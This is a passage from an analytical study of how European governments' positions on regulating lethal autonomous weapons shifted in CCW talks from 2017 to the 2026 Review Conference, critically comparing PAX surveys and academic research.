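Austria wanted to act early for this reason, before the technology reached the battlefield. The CCW had banned a weapon pre-emptively before. Its fourth protocol, adopted in 1995, prohibits blinding laser weapons, and Kayser and Beck cite it as an example of the convention's purpose. British diplomats did not accept the precedent, because states could quantify and understand exactly what those lasers did but still disagreed widely about what a LAWS was. This is a better objection than the missing record of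 harm, because states can prohibit a weapon before it has harmed anyone, as long as they know which weapon they are prohibiting.

The proposed mandate avoided part of the difficulty by focusing on control instead of technology, but negotiators would still have had to define sufficient control. France and Germany said that states could identify the relevant principles without an exact definition, which is probably true for a declaration, since it has no legal force. A treaty would need to be more precise, because soldiers, courts and weapon manufacturers would have to know what it required of them.

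The United Kingdom considered the debate "far from mature enough to consider legal options" and thought it impractical to ban an undefined concept. Wareham argued instead that states could best resolve their differences over human control while negotiating a new instrument. Both positions have some merit. Negotiations give governments a reason to agree on wording, but a government that fears the result has little reason to let them begin. Under the British approach, states could also postpone a treaty indefinitely by continuing to disagree about a definition.

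Estonia doubted that new law was necessary. It was not persuaded that weapons with autonomous functions are inherently unlawful, and wanted states to assess them case by case. This is an effective argument against a ban on every weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, but less so against the Austrian proposal, which concerned human control and did not assume that autonomy was inherently unlawful.

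Austria argued against relying on case-by-case assessment, saying that Article 36 "does not really create a common clear standard" and that parts of the review process are not transparent. Two governments could examine the same weapon, reach opposite conclusions and publish neither. Austria said that without a clear international norm, each state would interpret for itself what was acceptable, while a treaty would create legal certainty. Many European governments favoured more exchange of review practices, which could reduce these differences but could not oblige a state to reject a weapon that its own lawyers had approved.

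### Parliaments and the November meeting

Members of parliament were more willing than diplomats to call for a treaty. On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for international negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting LAWS. Six political groups from left to right had proposed the text. The Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also called for the EU to adopt a common position before the November meeting that would ensure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions.

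The members of parliament defined LAWS broadly as weapons without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. They included systems ranging from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight. They also stated that EU forces operated no such weapons. Whether that was correct depends on what counts as adequate control over a missile, and their own governments disagreed about that.

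The resolution put political pressure on governments but did not bind them. Parliament had already called for a ban in a resolution on armed drones, passed by 534 votes to 49 in February 2014. Four years later, most member states had not adopted that position. Kayser and Beck cite the 2018 vote in support of a treaty. The vote shows broad agreement among elected representatives, but the EU's statement to the November meeting still kept every option open.

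In Belgium, the same gap appeared between parliament and government. In July 2018, parliament called on the government to support international efforts to prohibit the use of killer robots and to ensure that the Belgian army would never use them. On 29 August, Belgian diplomats in Geneva supported a political declaration as the next step. The two positions are compatible if a declaration eventually leads to a prohibition, and Belgium left that possibility open. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in September that the government had so far ignored parliament's call.

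At the annual meeting in November, none of the 88 participating states opposed further talks, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), the campaign asked for at least four weeks of talks in 2019 and a new protocol. Most governments preferred the recommended ten days, but the parties settled on seven because Russia alone insisted on a cut. They renewed the existing mandate, adopting neither the negotiating mandate proposed by Austria, Brazil and Chile nor Germany's proposed focus on an outcome document.

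Arms Control Today, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, reported that Russia had blocked the consensus needed for negotiations. Boulanin and colleagues write that the United States was also reluctant to negotiate before the GGE had a working definition, and France, Israel and the United Kingdom had rejected negotiations in April. Even without Russia's opposition, the treaty mandate would probably have failed. The German proposal was much more modest, but it too needed consensus, whereas existing law remained in force without any decision.

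El Salvador and Morocco joined the call for a ban that week, which brought the campaign's list to 28. PAX complained that a small minority could block progress, and Kayser urged the states that wanted progress to look for other ways forward. In the 1990s, a group of states had already gone outside the CCW to negotiate the Anti-Personnel Mines Convention, after the CCW's amended protocol on mines fell short of a ban.

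## How European positions shifted from 2017 to 2026

"Crunch Time" was the second of three surveys that PAX published between 2017 and 2019. Some European governments changed their positions, but much of the apparent convergence across the surveys comes from changes in whose statements PAX collected and where it collected them. PAX itself concluded in 2019 that European governments were moving closer together.

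### Keeping Control and the problem of comparison

*Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017) covered the same 33 states as the 2018 survey but used a wider range of material. It drew on statements at the CCW and in other forums, working papers, national policies and other public information up to August 2017. PAX also sent written questions to foreign ministries, asking whether the government would attend the GGE, wanted to regulate or ban LAWS, and intended to develop or acquire weapons with autonomy in their critical functions. It also asked whether the government saw a need for meaningful human control and, if so, over which functions and when. *Keeping Control* quotes replies from at least eight governments, including Poland, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

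PAX arranged the survey results by theme, with chapters on definitions, concerns, regulation, human control, Article 36 reviews and the EU, and put short country entries in an annex. It made the modest recommendations that states agree on working definitions and make explicit where they draw the line on autonomy. PAX did not use its survey to argue for a treaty until a year later.

An entry from 2017 may combine four years of statements with a letter from the ministry, while an entry from 2018 normally covers two weeks of talks with a fixed agenda. A view recorded in 2017 can therefore be missing in 2018 even if the government still holds it. Croatia said in 2015 that a ban on weapons without meaningful human control should not be "unthinkable". Denmark wanted all use of force to remain under such control. Czechia warned against an absolute ban but thought states might regulate or prohibit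 "certain critical autonomous features". None of the three spoke at the 2018 sessions, so their entries for that year record no view.

The 2018 survey also omits the Icelandic parliament's resolution of June 2016, which favoured negotiating a global ban, and the Nordic statement on human responsibility that Iceland's government joined in 2015. Croatia and the Icelandic parliament were among those more sympathetic to prohibition, so their absence makes European support for new law in 2018 look somewhat weaker than it probably was.

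A government that has an entry for the first time may have held its view for years before stating it in public.

### What changed between 2017 and 2018

Austria is the clearest case of a policy change. In a 2015 working paper, it presented meaningful human control as a way of "evaluating LAWS on the basis of existing standards" in IHL. In 2016 it asked states to refrain from activities that could prejudge the outcome of the talks. In 2018 it wanted a binding prohibition and helped draft a negotiating mandate. Austrian diplomats said they had reached this position after years of discussion, so the difference between PAX's two entries on Austria is not just a result of which sources PAX chose.

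In 2017 the Holy See was the only European member of the CCW that called for a ban. The campaign's list of those calling for one then had 19 entries. Austria joined the list in April 2018, becoming the second European member to do so.

Liechtenstein and Luxembourg had no clear position in 2017. By the end of 2018 Liechtenstein saw a need for new legal obligations, and Luxembourg wanted meaningful human control over target selection and supported a political declaration. Estonia, Bulgaria and Slovenia had previously said little beyond supporting talks. The 2017 entry for Slovenia is a single sentence that misprints the country's name as Slovakia. In 2018 all three gave fuller positions. Estonia doubted that new law was necessary, Bulgaria backed a declaration as an interim step, and Slovenia suggested a protocol. None of the five reversed an earlier position, but they added to the number of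 governments with known views, and those views covered the whole range of options.

The United Kingdom and France seem to have moved towards accepting human control, though Britain's change was largely in wording. In 2016 Britain called meaningful human control "too subjective and ambiguous" and preferred to speak of "intelligent partnership". In its 2017 letter to PAX it called meaningful human control a "key concept", and British policy at the time was that weapons would always operate under human control. In 2018 it said that IHL always requires a minimum level of human control. Britain had objected to the word "meaningful" and had also complained that a rule based on the phrase would be open to a wide range of interpretations. The 2018 wording does little to prevent that.

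France made a similar move. It had criticised the term "meaningful" as vague and lacking technical accuracy, and in 2018 it spoke of "sufficient control" exercised through communication links. But it had already said in 2013 that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire.

Germany's entry seems to show a retreat. Kayser and Denk record that Germany proposed a declaration or code of conduct for the short and medium term, and a "moratorium or prohibition" for the long term. The 2018 entry omits the long-term option. Yet Badell and Schmitt (2022), in *Contested views* (*European Security*), report that Germany told the UN General Assembly in 2018 that it was open to banning LAWS. Kayser and Beck used a General Assembly statement for Liechtenstein, because it had not spoken in Geneva, but not for Germany, because it had. This is a reasonable rule for filling gaps, but it left out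 the part of Germany's position closest to PAX's own.

Sweden's position is harder to explain this way. At earlier meetings it said humans must continue to make "targeting decisions" and perform other critical functions. In 2018 it objected to the demand for human control at all times, citing an anti-ship missile that does not meet it. The two positions are compatible if Sweden considers the decision to launch the missile a targeting decision. Its earlier statement that humans should never be "out of the loop" applied specifically to force against persons, which fits its later suggestion to treat anti-personnel and anti-materiel weapons separately. Even so, Sweden's emphasis had shifted from what machines must not do to what existing weapons should be allowed to do.

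### The 2019 update

In *Convergence?*, Kayser and Beck (2019) narrowed the survey again. They used only statements from the five-day meeting in March 2019, because delegates spent the two-day August meeting commenting on a draft report. They also limited the entries almost entirely to the human element and the policy options, so definitions, on which governments had differed most visibly in 2018, no longer had their own section.

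Kayser and Beck count 20 European states that made statements in March, but present individual views for only 13. Spain aligned itself with the EU, and Sweden's statements were unavailable. Slovakia and Slovenia are missing altogether. Portugal is listed among the states that said nothing, yet the summary discusses a Portuguese proposal to use the Montreux Document as a model. The 2008 document restates how existing law applies to private military companies without creating new obligations. According to the summary, the Netherlands and Estonia supported the idea, but in their individual entries, Estonia only noted it "with interest" and the Netherlands asked for an interpretive guide without mentioning Montreux.

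The most substantial new proposal came from Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg. In a joint paper, they listed four characteristics that they would consider unacceptable in a lethal weapon:

- it can run through a targeting cycle, with the intention of applying lethal force, without any human intervention
- it can switch to lethal mode without any human intervention
- nobody can interrupt or deactivate its autonomous mode
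- it can redefine its mission or objective without any human intervention

Each characteristic would be a problem on its own, whereas the French definition of a LAWS combined several conditions. The third characteristic would have the widest effect. It would apparently rule out weapons that the Netherlands believed could be under meaningful human control even though nobody can stop them after launch. But Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg did not apply their list to particular weapons. They wanted a strong political declaration, a dedicated legal instrument, or both to prohibit systems with any of these characteristics.

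Kayser and Beck write that "progressively more states" were raising a treaty as an option, and name Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland besides Austria. The claim holds for Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg. Belgium had merely not ruled out legal options in 2018, and now named one. Luxembourg had looked ahead to a code of conduct, and now also mentioned a legal instrument, possibly with a positive obligation. Ireland had thought negotiations premature in August 2018. It still preferred a declaration in the short term, but now also saw merit in developing a legal instrument.

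Switzerland's position hardly changed between 2018 and 2019. In 2018 it was willing to join treaty negotiations if there was a consensus to start them. In 2019 it remained flexible in principle but raised several objections, including that a treaty might prohibit only the "tip of the iceberg" and so legitimise other weapons that might violate IHL.

Meanwhile, opponents of a treaty became more explicit. The Netherlands said that a new binding instrument was "not necessary", and Poland said that "we already have a legally binding instrument which is IHL". France called negotiations premature and "counterproductive". The United Kingdom said that a treaty would have "no practical effect" because the states best able to use the technology would not support it.

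Britain had not made this last argument in 2018, but "Crunch Time" already contained an answer to it. Kayser and Beck write that major powers often stay outside weapons treaties, but that the treaties still create norms that influence how those powers behave. They give no evidence for this effect, which would matter a great deal here because Britain's argument was about those powers.

PAX also blamed the CCW's consensus rule for the slow progress. A few states could weaken any text, and the Guiding Principles the GGE agreed in 2018 were "not much more than a reaffirmation" of existing law. A further principle, added in 2019, dealt with human-machine interaction but omitted the term "human control", which most states supported. In the draft report of the August meeting, the word "development" was still in brackets because governments had not agreed whether the GGE should develop a framework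 or only clarify and consider one. PAX therefore asked whether willing states should work on a treaty without the others.

### A "clear trend" towards convergence?

Kayser and Beck conclude that European views showed "a clear trend towards more convergence" since 2017. They had good evidence of agreement in 2019, when the EU's joint statement held that commanders should understand how a system works and how it is likely to affect its surroundings, and that humans must make the decisions on lethal force. The comparison with 2017 is weaker, because Kayser and Denk had already written that all European states saw the need for human control and agreed that there was a line autonomy must not cross. They were also generalising, since four of the 33 states had no clear position at the time. But if governments agreed on both points in 2017, repeating them in 2019 does not show a trend towards convergence.

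The comparison is weaker still because the group of speakers changed. The Holy See had wanted a ban, Liechtenstein new legal obligations and Slovenia a protocol, but none of them has an entry in 2019. Greece, Italy and Norway have none either. With fewer governments quoted on fewer topics, disagreement was less likely to appear.

Badell and Schmitt traced the positions of the EU and its member states from 2013 to 2020, using official documents and seven interviews held in 2020 and 2021. Four interviewees represented member states, two the EU and one the UN. Badell and Schmitt looked for "contestation", meaning objections to particular norms, and divided the talks into three stages: the informal meetings up to 2016, the GGE's work on the guiding principles up to 2019, and the search for a "normative and operational framework" after that.

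Badell and Schmitt agree with PAX that member states shared a commitment to IHL and human control, but found that disagreement over whether rules should be binding had deepened. France and Germany, which had jointly sponsored the political declaration, had moved further apart. France regarded the declaration as the end point, while Germany saw it as a step towards binding rules. By 2020 Germany was coordinating with Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand, a group that Badell and Schmitt describe as favouring a ban. France declined to join. Poland and Hungary moved closer to the United States, which preferred the existing rules.

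Member states also disagreed about whether the EU should speak for them. The EU delegation in Geneva wanted to submit a joint commentary on the guiding principles, but Austria opposed it, mainly because of the EU label rather than the content. Austria and its partners feared the label would weaken the trust of countries elsewhere whose support they needed for a treaty. Other governments objected because they considered the subject a matter of national sovereignty. The presence or absence of a joint EU position is therefore not a reliable sign of how closely governments agreed on the substance.

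Several of Badell and Schmitt's more interesting claims, including that Austria opposed the commentary, rest on an interview with one unnamed diplomat. They also write that Austria had supported the campaign's call "since the beginning", but Austria's earlier statements in *Keeping Control* do not show this. Germany's membership of a group favouring a ban seems inconsistent with a 2019 remark they quote, that Germany was working with France on measures short of a ban. Their main finding is still convincing, because PAX's own entries for 2019 show the same division over a treaty.

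The table traces seven governments through the three surveys and the study.

| Government | Up to August 2017 | 2018 | 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Urged restraint while talks continued | Proposed treaty negotiations | Ready to negotiate; worked with the group of nine |
| Estonia | Supported setting up the GGE | Not convinced that a treaty was needed | Still not convinced, but supported an outcome document |
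| France | Considered a ban premature | Proposed a declaration with Germany | Saw the declaration as the end point |
| Germany | Declaration first, prohibition possible later | Proposed a declaration; open to a ban at the General Assembly | Saw the declaration as a step to binding rules; joined the group of nine |
| Netherlands | Considered existing law sufficient | Open to discussing a declaration | Considered a new binding instrument unnecessary |
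| Poland | Favoured weapon reviews and export controls | Saw an opportunity for a declaration | Saw no need for a new legal framework |
| United Kingdom | Opposed a pre-emptive ban | Considered the debate too immature for legal options | Expected a treaty to have no practical effect |

Only Austria clearly changed its position on a treaty. Estonia became more willing to accept a document without legal force, and the others mostly restated or sharpened what they had said before. Governments converged somewhat on the middle option, a declaration or something like it, though some hoped it would lead to a treaty and others hoped it would make one unnecessary.

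EU institutions did not move steadily towards a ban either. In 2019 negotiators agreed to exclude autonomous weapons from the European Defence Fund, but member states could still pay for them from national budgets. According to Badell and Schmitt, the European Parliament softened its position in 2021 and accepted that armed forces might use LAWS if humans controlled target selection and the decision to attack.

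### From the rolling text to the Seventh Review Conference

The next formal change came in 2023, when the parties to the CCW gave the GGE a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Netherlands, as chair from 2024, drafted these elements in a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, the campaign to which PAX belonged. The Netherlands had considered a new instrument unnecessary in 2019, but a chair works on behalf of the whole group, so the text is not evidence that Dutch policy had changed.

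In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that took this view. Not all of them necessarily wanted a treaty. The mandate left the legal nature of the instrument open, so a government could accept the text and still hope to turn it into a declaration.

The Seventh Review Conference, which was to decide what would follow, was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference ended on Saturday morning, a day late. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the decisive dispute was over the word "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by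 consensus, an instrument".

Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots'* (2026), which The News International carried. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The GGE will continue drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the result should have legal force, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

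The figure of 100 is a worldwide total, so it does not measure European support. It also does not show where the seven governments in the table stood by then, because the positions listed there were already six or seven years old. In 2018 Austria wanted negotiations on a binding treaty, while France and Germany wanted a political declaration. The 2026 mandate commits the parties to neither, because the instrument could still become a binding protocol or remain without legal force.

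The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the GGE must now write an instrument, not only its elements. Supporters of a treaty were still disappointed. One diplomat from a country that favoured new law told Reuters that the result "could have been much worse", while Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a treaty put civilians at risk. Løvold points out that the parties would have to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol at a later meeting, where opponents could delay it again. Opponents could also object earlier, since the GGE has to agree on the text by consensus. Even if all European governments come to support a treaty by 2028, they may therefore still not obtain one within the CCW.
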